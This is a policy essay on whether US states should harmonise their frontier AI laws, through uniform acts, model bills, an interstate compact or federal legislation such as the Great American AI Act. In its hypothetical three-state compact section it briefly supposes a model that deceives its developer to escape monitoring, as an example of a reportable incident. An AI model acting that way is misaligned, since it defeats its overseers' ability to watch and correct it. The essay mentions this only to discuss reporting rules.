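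The ULC has found that legislatures have most widely accepted acts of this kind, which help commercial transactions flow across state lines. Its older criteria, which Hecht reproduced, list them first and give the UCC and the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as examples.

The ULC and ALI also license the code's text to publishers, and income from the resulting endowment covers part of the cost of each revision. They are still working on the code. The Uniform Law Commission's *New ULC Study and Drafting Committees (Feb 2026)* (2026) announced a fast-track project on who should bear the loss from fraudulent checks and wire transfers, which may lead to new comments rather than new statutory text. Stetson University reported that one of its law professors began work as a reporter for the project that summer.

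Frontier AI law differs from this in ways that count against a uniform act. A large frontier developer is always the regulated party, so it cares a lot about what the rules require. Safety advocates care just as much but have opposing aims. The code relieved a very large number of businesses of a daily nuisance, whereas a uniform frontier AI act would simplify compliance for a few companies, all of which can afford specialist lawyers.

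But the administrative details of a frontier AI law do resemble commercial law, so the comparison with the UCC works best for them. Nobody has much reason to prefer one incident form over another, or to care whether developers file reports through a web portal or by email. Developers and agencies would both gain if every state used the same form, even if the states still disagreed about audits.

### Does frontier AI meet the ULC's criteria?

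Before recommending a drafting committee, the screeners have to consider how far a proposal would:

- offer "the prospect of uniform or widespread adoption", given likely support and opposition;
- meet a need in the states for "more effective and efficient law";
- help in "shaping the law, especially in newly emerging areas";
- preserve traditional areas of state governance and "not become preempted by federal law";
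- involve "social, economic, or political controversy that would inhibit the success of the project".

The criteria used to be less favorable to new technology. Under the version in Hecht's memo, the ULC was, as a general rule, to avoid subjects that were "entirely novel" and on which no legislative or administrative experience existed. It was also to avoid subjects that were controversial because the states had different policies or philosophies. The current text contains no warning against novelty. For emerging areas of law, screeners are to take doubts about uniformity into account, but these "should not preclude a decision to study a topic".

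Even under the old rule, frontier AI would no longer count as entirely novel. No state had a frontier AI law in force in August 2025, so a drafting committee would have had to invent thresholds and definitions. It could now start with three statutes that agree on most of them.

There is much less practical experience, since New York and Illinois start taking incident reports only in January 2027. A study committee that reported in early 2028 would have about a year of evidence from all three agencies, which is a reason to start a study now and draft later.

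Widespread adoption looks much less likely. Center Forward (2026), a Washington policy group, describes California as home to the world's leading AI companies, and few other states have a large frontier developer. A commissioner in Nebraska would have to ask legislators to spend part of a short session on a law for a few out-of-state companies that already publish their safety documents for California.

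Supporters could fairly answer that such a law protects the people who would be harmed, wherever the developer is based. A cyberattack that shut down hospitals in Omaha would matter to Nebraska even if the model came from San Francisco. A small state would also be better off adopting a ready-made act than drafting its own, because few small states have staff who understand frontier models. Still, concern about a possible disaster motivates most legislatures less than requests from local businesses, which got the UCC enacted.

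The doubt about adoption matters because, under its current criteria, the ULC issues a *uniform* act only if it expects a large number of states to enact it and uniformity is a principal objective. Otherwise it issues a *model* act. Developers badly want uniformity, but if the ULC expected only eight or ten states to act, it would have to issue a model act under these criteria. Commissioners promote model acts, in the words of the older policy, "without the same emphasis on adhering to the verbatim text". The ULC could therefore spend three or four years on a text that states felt free to rewrite.

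Critics may also question whether a uniform act is needed. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) argued that state laws increasingly work as a de facto national standard. If so, a uniform act would mostly tidy up differences that companies can already live with. But the Massachusetts Senate's plan for evaluations every four months suggests that the differences may grow, and an act that took until 2029 to write would have to fit the state laws in force by then.

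Preemption is probably the biggest risk to the project. In a September 2025 report, the Carnegie Endowment found the strongest case for federal AI regulation in model development, which it called a national industry where the federal government was building unique expertise, though it saw possible value in near-term state experiments with transparency rules. On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes it as essentially a federal version of the California, New York and Illinois regime, with a product-safety system added. If Congress passed a similar law while a ULC committee was still drafting, most of the committee's work could be wasted.

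The subject is also politically divided, though less so than AI regulation in general. OpenAI and safety groups both support the basic duties to publish and report, but even the leading AI companies disagree about outside evaluations. Under the commission's current criteria, controversy counts against a project when it would hinder the project's success, so a committee could improve its chances by limiting the act to the basic duties. But safety advocates would then have little reason to help pass the act, because they can win more by working on one state at a time.

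Frontier AI looks like a good subject for a study committee but a doubtful one for a drafting committee. A study costs little because the committee typically doesn't meet in person, and the ULC wants to start more studies than will lead to drafting. To justify drafting, someone would have to show that legislatures outside the few states with a direct interest want a uniform act.

### What the ULC has done about AI

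The ULC has worked on technology for years. It set up a Committee on Technology to vet a growing number of proposals, and it credits the committee's advice with helping it launch projects on virtual currency, drones and highly automated vehicles.

The Uniform Law Commission's main AI project concerns state governments' own use of the technology. *ULC 2023 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2023) records that the commission approved a study committee on the subject that July, and the commission announced the committee in September. The Consumer Data Industry Association, a trade group, published the committee's charge, which was to consider rules for buying AI tools, auditing them, disclosing what they can do, avoiding bias, and letting people appeal decisions.

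In April 2024 the committee received the Uniform Law Commission's *Survey of the Legal Landscape on the Government Use of AI*, a memo on federal guidance and state bills on procurement, impact assessments, testing and human review. The commission's *Study Committees* still listed the project in April 2026. By then the study had lasted more than two and a half years, though a study should normally take a year or less.

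Meanwhile, states adopted their own rules. WashU Law's *Government Use of AI*, a table of laws and orders, lists measures that took effect between January 2024 and December 2025 in at least eight states, including Maryland, Montana and Kentucky. The delay may have had causes specific to that committee, but its work is the ULC's only direct attempt at AI regulation so far. Any uniform text it produces will arrive after many states have chosen their own.

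The ULC has not since started a project on frontier AI. In February 2026 it announced two drafting committees, on deed fraud and pet custody after divorce. It also announced five studies, including one on whether shops must accept cash and another on subscription fees for features already built into a car. The studies on its April list that came closest to frontier AI were on brain data, children's online safety, and the use of a person's name and likeness. A drafting project on pornographic deepfakes was inactive in May.

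The Uniform Law Commission (2026) had seven drafts on the agenda for its July 2026 annual meeting, none of them about AI. Stradley Ronon reported that the commissioners approved four, on trusts and estates, Indian child welfare, professional licenses for military families, and property transfers to minors. They debated the other three, on child entertainers, commercial financing and deed fraud, without a final vote.

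The American Law Institute (ALI), the ULC's partner on the UCC, has chosen a different AI topic. An ALI group met in June 2026 to work on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which concerns who pays when AI causes harm. The principles are guidance rather than a statute for legislatures to pass.

### What a uniform frontier AI act might contain

A drafting committee would have to decide which parts of the law every state should enact word for word. ULC drafters often put brackets around the parts that a state should fill in or may leave out. The table below illustrates how they might divide a frontier AI act, though the ULC has not proposed anything like it.

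| Part of the act | Same text in every state | Left to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Computing and revenue thresholds; definitions of frontier model, catastrophic risk and trade secret | Nothing |
| Published documents | The ten framework topics; the contents of a transparency report; grounds for redaction | Nothing |
| Incident reports | Types of incident; a 72-hour deadline and the event that starts it; one form | Which agency receives the form |
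| Sharing | Permission for state agencies to exchange confidential reports, and a duty to protect them | Staffing and security arrangements |
| Outside review | A standard audit article, in brackets | Whether to enact the article |
| Enforcement | Conduct that counts as a violation | Maximum penalties and fees |
| Interpretation | A duty on courts and agencies to consider how other enacting states read the act | Nothing |

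The clearest gain from a uniform act would be in the incident rules. The act could adopt the New York and Illinois deadline, which companies will have to follow from January 2027 anyway, and a comment could explain how much evidence is enough for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. To close the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed, the committee could also add a category for serious intrusions during testing and recommend the change to every state at once.

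The ULC has already written an act similar to the rows on reporting and sharing. Companies planning a large merger must notify federal antitrust agencies. Under the Uniform Antitrust Pre-Merger Notification Act, they send the same filing to state attorneys general, who must keep it confidential but can share it with their counterparts in other states that have enacted the act. The commissioners first debated the act in July 2023 and approved it a year later, according to the Uniform Law Commission's *ULC 2024 Annual Meeting Highlights* (2024). States can pass it without agreeing on which mergers to oppose. A frontier AI act that covered only definitions, forms and sharing could appeal to states that disagree about how strict to be.

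Such a narrow act would leave the most expensive differences between states in place. If the audit article were bracketed as optional, Illinois could keep its yearly audit and another state could leave audits out, but developers would still pay for whatever the strictest state required. If the committee made audits compulsory, some legislatures that would have passed the rest of the act might reject it. The committee could also write a single audit standard for states that choose to require audits, so that one auditor's report would satisfy all of them. That would help developers even if half the states left the article out.

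The act also could not make the agencies agree. The interpretation clause would require New York's office to consider California's view of an incident, but the office could still reject it. A developer that got two different answers could not appeal to any authority over both agencies, and its only recourse would be to litigate in each state's courts.

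## The case for an interstate compact

An interstate compact could supply the shared authority that a uniform act lacks and commit each state to keeping the common text. States know compacts well. According to the Insurance Compact's *FAQ*, more than 200 exist, on subjects from water rights to professional licensing, and states belong to at least 25 on average.

In return, states give up some control. How much depends partly on how they draft the compact and partly on court decisions about when a compact needs Congress's consent and how easily a member can leave.

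### How states make a compact

One state offers a compact by enacting its text as a statute, and a second state accepts by enacting the same text. The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact (the Insurance Compact), under which states jointly approve life insurance and similar products, began this way in March 2004, when Colorado passed it and Utah followed.

The statutes have to match because each one is a party's copy of the contract. Florida's legislature passed a version with its own changes, including applying Florida's public-records laws to the commission's confidential papers whenever Florida officials held them and, in some circumstances, opting out of future standards. The commission refused to recognize Florida as a member, as Carlton Fields' *Florida Remains a Non-Member of The Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Commission* explains. New York changed parts of California's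 SB 53 in its own law without asking California, which a compact would not have allowed.

Drafters usually set a minimum number of members because a joint agency costs money to run. The Insurance Compact's commission could not start work until either 26 states or states with more than 40% of the national market had joined. It met both thresholds in May 2006 and accepted its first filing in June 2007. The Multistate Tax Compact, on taxing companies that operate in several states, needed only seven members and took effect in August 1967, about seven months after states first saw a draft.

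Compact commissions differ widely in their powers. The Insurance Compact's rules have the force of law in its member states. The Multistate Tax Commission can only recommend rules, which each state may adopt, change or ignore, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States Steel Corp. v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978).

The states also have to decide who pays. Some commissions charge their members dues. The Insurance Compact takes no money from states, and fees from insurers supplied nearly all of its $4.0 million revenue in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Fees did not cover its costs in the early years, so it borrowed about $2.7 million from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the organization of state insurance regulators. It expects to finish repaying that money in 2029.

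Finally, a compact normally lets its members withdraw. Under the Insurance Compact's withdrawal clause, which appears in the West Virginia Legislature's *Withdrawal, default and termination*, a state remains bound until it repeals the statute it joined under. Products the commission has already approved generally keep their approval in that state after it withdraws.

### The Insurance Compact at work

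Life insurers sell nationally, but before the compact they needed each state's approval for every product they wanted to sell there. State regulators also had reason to cooperate because Congress had called on them to modernize or face federal action, possibly including federal insurance regulation that would preempt state law, according to the *Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact Resolution* from ALEC, an association of state legislators and businesses. The NAIC wrote the compact to give insurers one place to file while keeping the states in charge.

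An insurer with a new annuity can submit it once, through an electronic system, and select member states where it is licensed. The commission's staff check the product against a detailed uniform standard. They have 60 days, not counting the time the insurer takes to answer objections, and their approval applies in every state the insurer selected. By the end of 2025 they had approved 15,770 products, which would otherwise have needed about 559,600 separate state filings, or roughly 35 per product. The office has about 19 people. Insurers can still choose to file with each state separately.

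A new standard is open for public comment for 60 days. It then needs approval from two-thirds of a 14-member management committee and two-thirds of the full commission, where each member has one vote. The six members with the largest insurance markets always have seats on the committee, which gives big states some protection against being outvoted. The standard takes effect 90 days after the commission sends a notice, and no legislature has to act.

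A state can opt out of a standard and stay in the compact. Its legislature can do this at any time and for any reason, and its regulator can do it by regulation after notifying the commission within ten days of the standard's publication. From then on, the commission cannot approve products for that state under that standard. Oregon opted out of a standard for one kind of variable annuity in 2025.

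The commission sometimes changes a standard to keep a state from opting out. Colorado asked for an exception on long-term care insurance because its law and binding court rulings forbid insurers from setting prices by gender. In August 2026 the commission approved a narrow exception by the required two-thirds vote, as the Insurance Compact's *Compact Chronicles* (2026) reports. The life insurers' trade association objected, correctly, that this would weaken uniformity, but Colorado's opting out would have weakened it more.

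South Carolina was the first state to leave the compact altogether, Hilton (2023) noted in *North Dakota the 47th jurisdiction to join the interstate insurance compact*. In December 2021, the commission voted to keep a rule that let it approve increases of less than 15% in the price of long-term care insurance. A new South Carolina law required the state's insurance department to rule on every increase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *South Carolina Withdraws From Interstate Insurance Compact* (2022). The state repealed its compact statute on May 16, 2022. Insurers could keep selling products the commission had already approved but could no longer add South Carolina to new filings, according to the Insurance Compact's *Filer Announcement*.

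At the end of 2025 the compact had 48 members, made up of 46 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Illinois is a member, but California, New York, Florida and South Carolina are not. In 2015 the New York State Senate published a bill to join, and LegiScan's *NY A06350*, a bill from the 2023–24 session, made the same case in almost the same words.

California and New York, two of the three states with frontier AI laws, have stayed out of the insurance compact that is the closest working precedent for a joint AI regulator, probably because large states have less to gain from it. They already employ many insurance specialists, and slow paperwork will keep few insurers out of a market as big as California's. The same could hold for AI, since both states are building their own expertise and no leading developer can easily avoid them. Both have joined other compacts, though. New York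 shares the Port Authority with New Jersey, and California belonged to the Multistate Tax Compact for 38 years.

An AI compact would also offer companies less than the insurance compact does. Insurers cannot sell a product until a regulator approves it, so faster approval earns them money, and one filing replaces about 35. The frontier AI laws do not require approval before a release. A developer would save some lawyers' time by filing a single incident report instead of reporting to three states.

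The better argument for an AI commission is that it could settle disagreements. In August 2026, the insurance commission adopted a procedure for reviewing questions about how a standard applies while staff are still examining a product. The three states' AI regulators will have no equivalent procedure.

### When Congress has to approve

The Constitution's Compact Clause forbids a state to enter "any Agreement or Compact with another State" without the consent of Congress. The Supreme Court has read the clause more narrowly than its literal wording since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), a boundary dispute. In that case, Justice Stephen Field gave examples of agreements that could not possibly concern the United States, such as a plan by two states to drain a malarial district on their border. He concluded that states need consent only for a combination that increases their "political power"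 in a way that may encroach on federal supremacy.

The Court also found that Congress had tacitly accepted the boundary, so Field's test was not strictly necessary to the result. The Court first based a decision on the test in 1976, in another boundary case. Two years later, it applied the test to a compact with a standing commission.

U.S. Steel and other large companies faced audits by the Multistate Tax Commission, and they argued that the whole compact was void. Supporters had introduced twelve bills in Congress to approve it, and all had failed. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the compact by seven votes to two. The majority accepted that states acting together might have more leverage over companies, but said that what matters is their power relative to the national government. It gave three reasons why the compact did not increase that power:

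- The member states could do nothing under the compact that they could not do alone.
- They had delegated no sovereign power, because each could reject the commission's rules.
- Each could leave at any time.

The Court did not object to the number of states or to a permanent agency. But it agreed with the companies that a compact's potential effect on federal supremacy counts, even if the compact has had no such effect yet.

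A commission that receives AI incident reports from companies everywhere looks safe on the first point if it collects only what its members already demand. New York can require a report from a developer in Texas whose model people use in New York, and a commission could collect that report on New York's behalf, much as the tax commission audited companies for states that asked. If the commission also demanded reports about a model that nobody had developed, deployed or operated in any member state, it would be doing something no member could do alone, and the compact would probably need Congress's consent.

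On the second point, the states delegate very little if the commission only forwards the reports and publishes statistics, but a good deal if it decides for every member whether an event was a critical safety incident, or adds new kinds of incident by rule. Even then, the states would not automatically need Congress's consent. The Court said that judges should assess a commission's powers by their effect on the balance between the states and the federal government, and the Insurance Compact has made binding rules for two decades although Congress has never voted to approve it. Still, *U.S. Steel* is much weaker support for a commission that makes binding rules than for an advisory one. The states can easily satisfy the third point by allowing members to leave.

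A challenger could also point out that the federal government has actively opposed state attempts to regulate frontier AI, as CSIS notes. President Trump attacked "50 discordant" state standards in a December 2025 executive order, and on January 9, 2026, the Justice Department set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026). An executive order is not a statute, and a president's opposition to state rules doesn't make a compact a threat to federal supremacy. But the subject is closer to federal responsibilities than corporate income tax is, because these laws address weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A court might therefore see more potential for conflict with national defense policy here than one did in a tax audit.

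The same clause also requires a state to get Congress's consent for an agreement with a foreign power (Congressional Research Service, *Interstate Compacts*, 2023). The commission could therefore need approval for a formal deal to exchange confidential incident reports with the British government's AI Security Institute, even if the compact itself did not require it.

The three existing laws raise none of these problems. In *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors* (1985), the Supreme Court doubted that two New England states had made a compact by passing similar banking laws. The states had created no joint body, neither law depended on the other state's action, each state could amend its law alone, and neither law required the other state to adopt the same restriction. All four points are also true of SB 53 and the laws that copied it.

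### What approval would change

States might want Congress's consent to a compact even if they don't need it. In *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), a case about moving prisoners between states for trial, the Supreme Court held that congressional consent turns a compact into federal law if Congress could legislate on its subject. Congress could surely legislate on AI models sold across the country.

A compact approved by Congress can override inconsistent state law, so a member state could not undercut the shared reporting rules with a later statute. Companies could take disputes about the compact's meaning to federal court, and the Supreme Court could give developers one final answer when two states interpret it differently. Approval would also remove most of the basis for the Justice Department's argument that the shared rules unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, because the rules would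 also be federal law. It would not protect laws outside the compact, such as Illinois's audit requirement, unless Congress covered them.

Congressional approval also makes it easier for states to give a commission real authority. Congress had approved the compact that created a commission to control sewage in the Ohio River, and in 1951 the Supreme Court rejected West Virginia's claim that it could not delegate its regulatory power to that commission. State courts can more easily limit a commission's authority when Congress has not approved the compact. Colorado's Supreme Court, for example, held that a standard issued under the Insurance Compact, which Congress had not approved, could not override a state statute.

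Congress can consent to a compact before or after states negotiate it, and it can set an end date or attach conditions. It might require members of a frontier AI compact to impose no further frontier AI duties of their own. OpenAI would probably like that condition, but some safety advocates would rather have no compact than accept it.

Congress seems unlikely to consent to a compact anyway. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Congress "has stalled" on AI regulation while states move ahead. Consent takes the form of a law, so it normally goes to the president for signature, as the New York and New Jersey port compact did in 1953. President Trump has called for one federal standard. If Congress could agree to approve the states' frontier AI rules, it could probably agree to enact similar ones itself. One advantage of a compact as a compromise is that members of Congress could vote for a finished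 text without having to create or fund a federal agency.

### How firmly a compact holds its members

A compact's appeal as a commitment depends on members staying in it, but two recent cases show how easily they can leave or ignore it.

New York and New Jersey formed the Waterfront Commission in 1953 to fight organized crime at their shared port. They gave it power to license dockworkers and conduct investigations, and Congress approved the compact. Most of the port's workers were then on the New York side. By 2018 more than 80% of the work took place on the New Jersey side, and New Jersey's legislature voted to leave, partly because it thought the commission overregulated the port. New York objected, and the compact had no clause about withdrawal.

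In *New York v. New Jersey* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that New Jersey could withdraw from its compact with New York. Justice Brett Kavanaugh started from ordinary contract law, under which either side can end a contract that calls for continuing performance with no end date. He added that states do not lightly give up their sovereign powers, so a compact that does not mention withdrawal should not be read as forbidding it. The ruling does not cover compacts that settle boundaries, divide water or convey property.

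*New York v. New Jersey* still lets states write stricter withdrawal terms into a compact, and the decision lists several examples. The Snake River Compact required both legislatures and Congress to agree before either state could leave. The Delaware River Basin Compact lets a state end it alone only after 100 years. An AI compact that ran an incident portal would call for continuing performance from its members, so under the decision a member could leave unless the text limited that right. A legislature might accept a two-year notice period, though hardly any would bind itself to AI rules for a century.

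California's experience with the Multistate Tax Compact raises a different problem, which is that a state can stay in a compact but stop following its shared terms. In 1957 the Uniform Law Commission (ULC) wrote a uniform act with a formula for dividing a company's income among the states that tax it. Few states adopted the act until Congress began considering federal rules in the 1960s. States then drafted the tax compact as an alternative to federal rules and included the ULC's formula. California joined in 1974.

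Under the formula, California averaged the shares of a company's property, payroll and sales that were in the state. A company with 40%, 30% and 20% would therefore pay California tax on 30% of its income. In 1993 California decided to count sales twice, which reduced that company's figure to 27.5%. A company with 20% of its sales in California but no property or payroll there went from about 6.7% to 10%. The change favored businesses based in California, and other states were making the same change. Six companies sued for refunds of about $34 million, arguing that the compact entitled them to choose the old formula.

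The taxpayers lost. In *The Gillette Company v. Franchise Tax Board*, Justice Corrigan (2015) concluded for the court that the tax compact was not a binding contract. The member states had no obligations to each other under it, they could join and leave freely, and the commission had only advisory power. Other members had also treated the compact as non-binding. Florida removed the formula from its own law, and the commission still called the state a "member in good standing". By 2015 only seven of the 16 members used the original formula.

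The Tax Foundation complained that states had adopted the compact to head off federal interference and then, once the threat had faded, claimed that it had never bound them. That seems a fair description of the politics. The threat of federal preemption also gives states a reason to align their AI laws now, and they would have less reason to keep them aligned if it went away.

*U.S. Steel* held that the tax compact did not need Congress's approval because its commission could only advise and its members could leave freely. *Gillette* held, for much the same reasons, that the compact did not bind California. If states design an AI compact to be as safe as possible from a challenge over congressional consent, they may therefore get one that each of them can disregard.

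They have some room between those extremes. Each member could promise to treat a report filed through a joint portal as satisfying its own law, provided the others do the same. Members would then have a real exchange of obligations, which the tax compact lacked, while giving the commission little power. The compact could also bar members from changing the shared terms on their own but let them leave after proper notice. No court has ruled on an arrangement like this for AI, but it resembles the Insurance Compact more than the tax compact. Only one state has left the Insurance Compact.

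### A hypothetical compact for California, New York and Illinois

Nobody appears to have proposed an interstate compact on AI. The closest match by title is The Regulatory Review's *A New State and Federal Compact for Artificial Intelligence*, by David Beier. Beier uses "compact" loosely for a division of work in which the federal government leads on national security and states keep control of matters such as data centers. He supports SB 53 as a temporary measure and does not propose a contract among states.

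Suppose California, New York and Illinois formed a Frontier AI Reporting Compact. Developers would report critical safety incidents through one portal and file one frontier AI framework, which all three states would accept. A commission of one official from each state would run the portal and write the forms. Each state would keep its own power to investigate and sue.

Suppose a developer concludes on a Monday morning in 2027 that one of its models probably deceived it to escape monitoring, in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. Without the compact, it would have to tell New York's new office and two Illinois agencies by Thursday morning, and California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. With the compact, it would fill in one form by Thursday. All four agencies would see the same facts at the same time, and the commission's staff could ask follow-up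 questions once.

To get there, each legislature would have to give something up:

| Part of the law | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident deadline | Its 15 days, if the states choose 72 hours | Nothing | Nothing |
| Control of incoming reports | Its emergency office's separate process | Its new office's separate process | Two agencies' separate process |
| Framework wording | Its looser "describes how" a developer "approaches" risks, if the states choose New York's text | Nothing | The same as California |
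| Federal reporting rules as a substitute | Its power to accept one alone | Its power to accept one alone | The same, and perhaps its demand that the federal rule include audits |
| Changes to shared definitions | Its freedom to amend alone | The same | The same |

Most of these concessions are small. California would lose the most text, but a developer that operates in all three states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline anyway. New York's legislators would keep the framework wording they bargained for, and it would apply in two more states. Illinois would have to decide how important it is for a future federal rule to include audits, since one portal cannot easily apply two policies on whether a federal report is enough.

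The last row is much harder. On its own, California could extend SB 53 to incidents during testing, such as the Hugging Face attack, in a single legislative session. Under the compact, it would need New York and Illinois to pass the same amendment or the commission to add the category by rule. Waiting for three legislatures could leave a known gap open for a year or more. A commission rule would be quicker and would close the gap in all three states at once, but only if the legislatures had delegated that power, which carries legal risks.

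The three states could get around this by treating the shared rules as a minimum, but they would soon have different forms again in practice. California could then require extra incident reports on its own. Even if the portal showed the extra questions only to developers that operate in California, every leading developer would see them, because they all operate there.

Confidentiality would also cause trouble. Developers would send descriptions of security failures to a body shared by three states, each with its own public-records law. The legislatures would have to let a single confidentiality rule override all three laws. Florida's legislature refused to do this for insurance, which was one of the reasons the state stayed out of the Insurance Compact. Journalists and safety groups might well object too, because a compact could make it harder to get documents that one state would have released.

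If a three-state AI commission gave each state one vote and decided by majority, New York and Illinois could impose a form or a definition on California, home of OpenAI and Anthropic. California has refused such terms before. When it joined the Multistate Tax Compact, its statute provided for automatic withdrawal if the commission dropped a rule that decisions needed a majority of the member states and also a majority of their combined population, according to the California Supreme Court. The statute also provided for automatic withdrawal if a clause on binding arbitration was activated. California has more people than New York and Illinois together, so the tax compact's voting rule would give it a veto in the AI commission, though it would still need one other state's vote to pass anything.

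Adopting rules by majority vote, with a right to opt out, might work better. Each state could reject a rule it couldn't accept, as members of the Insurance Compact can. But an opt-out would matter more in a compact of three states, where it would leave a third of the members outside the rule, than in one with 48 members, where it hardly disturbs the system.

Withdrawal would also be more serious with so few members. The Insurance Compact continued without South Carolina, but New Jersey's departure from the two-member Waterfront Commission compact ended the commission. New Jersey's state police were to take over the commission's work on their side of the port. An AI commission could survive the loss of Illinois, but if California left, the other two states might see little reason to keep paying for it. Each state should therefore keep its own reporting law, suspended while the compact is in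 force, so that developers would still have to report incidents the day after a withdrawal.

The commission should be easy to fund. The insurance commission spent about $3.6 million in 2025 and collected fees from 291 companies. If an AI commission cost the same and five large developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $730,000 a year, which is under 0.15% of the $500 million revenue threshold in the three laws. New York and Illinois already plan to charge developers for administering their laws, so part of this cost would replace those fees.

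Like a narrow uniform act, the compact would leave the more contentious parts of each state's law unchanged. Illinois could keep its annual audit, and California its whistleblower protections for AI company employees, which Center Forward lists among SB 53's main provisions. Massachusetts could still join the portal if it passed a law requiring outside evaluations.

A compact may most benefit small states that have no frontier AI law yet and could not justify hiring their own specialists. By joining, a state such as New Mexico would get the incident reports and an expert reading of them, and its attorney general could act on them. Regulators and insurers at the Insurance Compact's 2025 meetings similarly said that coordinated reviews help states with limited expertise. But New Mexico would have to enact the three founders' text unchanged, despite having had no part in writing it.

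## The cases for leaving alignment to Congress and for letting states differ

Model bills, uniform acts and interstate compacts bind only the states that adopt them. People who want Congress to set the rules see this as a decisive weakness, while others see it as a benefit because a state that writes its own law may find a better rule.

### The case for Congress

One argument for a federal law is that a state's AI rules can affect people who have no vote in that state. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object that a few large Democratic states are imposing their preferences on the whole country. By their count, California, Colorado, Illinois and New York had produced almost a quarter of the more than 1,000 AI bills then pending. A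 voter in Ohio uses the same models as a voter in California but cannot vote for California's legislators, whereas both can vote for members of Congress. Frazier added in testimony to a House subcommittee in September 2025 that a national problem does not become the states' to solve because Congress has failed to act on it.

This objection is fairly weak against a law that only makes companies publish documents, because people in Ohio can read the documents too and lose nothing. It is much stronger against a law that changes or delays the product. The original RAISE Act would have barred the release of unsafe models, so New York could have kept a model from people in every other state.

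The holdout problem is similar. A state with no frontier AI law does little harm to the others, because developers still publish their frameworks to comply with California's law. The greater danger is a state that forbids what California requires. Persuasion might stop that state, but only Congress can override its law.

The other main argument is about expertise. Bullock (2026) makes it well in *Congress Should Do Something*, although he supports the existing state laws. He thinks advanced AI may need serious regulation within ten years and possibly within two. He argues that only the federal government has the staff, legal powers and national security role to regulate it, and that the government should start building the necessary agency now because this will take more than a few months. His example of acting without such an agency is from June 12, 2026, when the Trump administration used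 export-control powers to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. The rules were not written for AI, and in practice this forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public.

Bullock also doubts that a state can run a good audit system. The Illinois law tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but gives no agency explicit power to define them. Developers choose and pay their own auditors, so he expects auditors to compete by being easy to work with. A federal agency could license auditors, revoke their licenses and set rules on conflicts of interest.

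Lehane's related point, that states lack access to classified systems, matters most for testing. A state evaluator checking whether a model helps people make biological weapons may not know which steps intelligence agencies worry about. But this is a reason for the federal government to test models, which it can do without abolishing state disclosure laws. CSIS notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already has testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. California's law has also been in force all year.

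### What the White House has tried

President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so this one gave federal agencies a list of tasks, several of them due by March 11, 2026. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, went through the list in June for the Washington Legal Foundation and found that only the Justice Department had met its deadline:

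- The Justice Department had set up its AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department had not published its list of "onerous" state AI laws, or the notice that would make those states ineligible for some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Trade Commission had not explained when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was still waiting for the Commerce Department's list. Within 90 days of its publication, the FCC was to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

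The FCC task is closest to the frontier AI transparency laws. It is also legally doubtful, because Congress created the FCC to regulate communications and has never clearly given it authority over AI models.

The task force's first success was against the Colorado AI Act, which dealt with algorithmic discrimination rather than frontier AI. xAI sued to block the act on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. Colorado's attorney general agreed the same day to pause enforcement, and the court blocked the law three days after that. Colorado has since replaced the act with a milder one. The lawsuit clearly put pressure on the state, but because Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, we can infer little from the case about how a court would rule if California defended SB 53.

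Jung pointed out that lawsuits can remove only one law at a time, and that the department had relied on a private company to bring this one. By March 2026 the White House was turning to Congress. It published a legislative framework that would override conflicting state AI laws. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the framework would leave states some authority, including over generally applicable laws and their own use of AI.

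The Senate had already rejected a blunter plan in the summer of 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Bullock says the moratorium would have replaced state rules with "essentially nothing". That probably explains much of the margin, and it is why later proposals have offered federal rules in exchange for limiting state ones.

### The Great American AI Act

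The most developed federal proposal is the Great American AI Act. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released it as a 269-page discussion draft to gather comments before introducing a bill (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework*, 2026).

According to Bullock, its frontier AI provisions would require developers to publish safety frameworks and model cards and to report incidents. Some of this language comes almost word for word from SB 53. CAISI would get $100 million a year, leave the standards institute that houses it and become something close to a regulator. It would license private auditors, and the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for the documents companies publish.

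In return, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" for three years. The draft defines development as what a developer does to a model before deployment, including choosing training objectives, training and fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to deploy. States would keep their general laws and could still regulate "post-deployment activities".

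Bullock calls this the best federal framework anyone has proposed for frontier AI, but he thinks passing it as written would do more harm than good, mainly because of the preemption clause.

Bullock's first worry is how many state laws the clause would void. Some commentators think it covers only the three frontier AI laws and any similar ones that follow. Bullock expects courts to read it more broadly, because in past cases they have considered a state law's effects as well as its stated subject. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not let states do. By the same reasoning, a state law about chatbots for children might be void if a company could obey it only by retraining its model. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly void parts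 of a broad Texas AI law and Colorado's replacement act, and might void Idaho's chatbot law.

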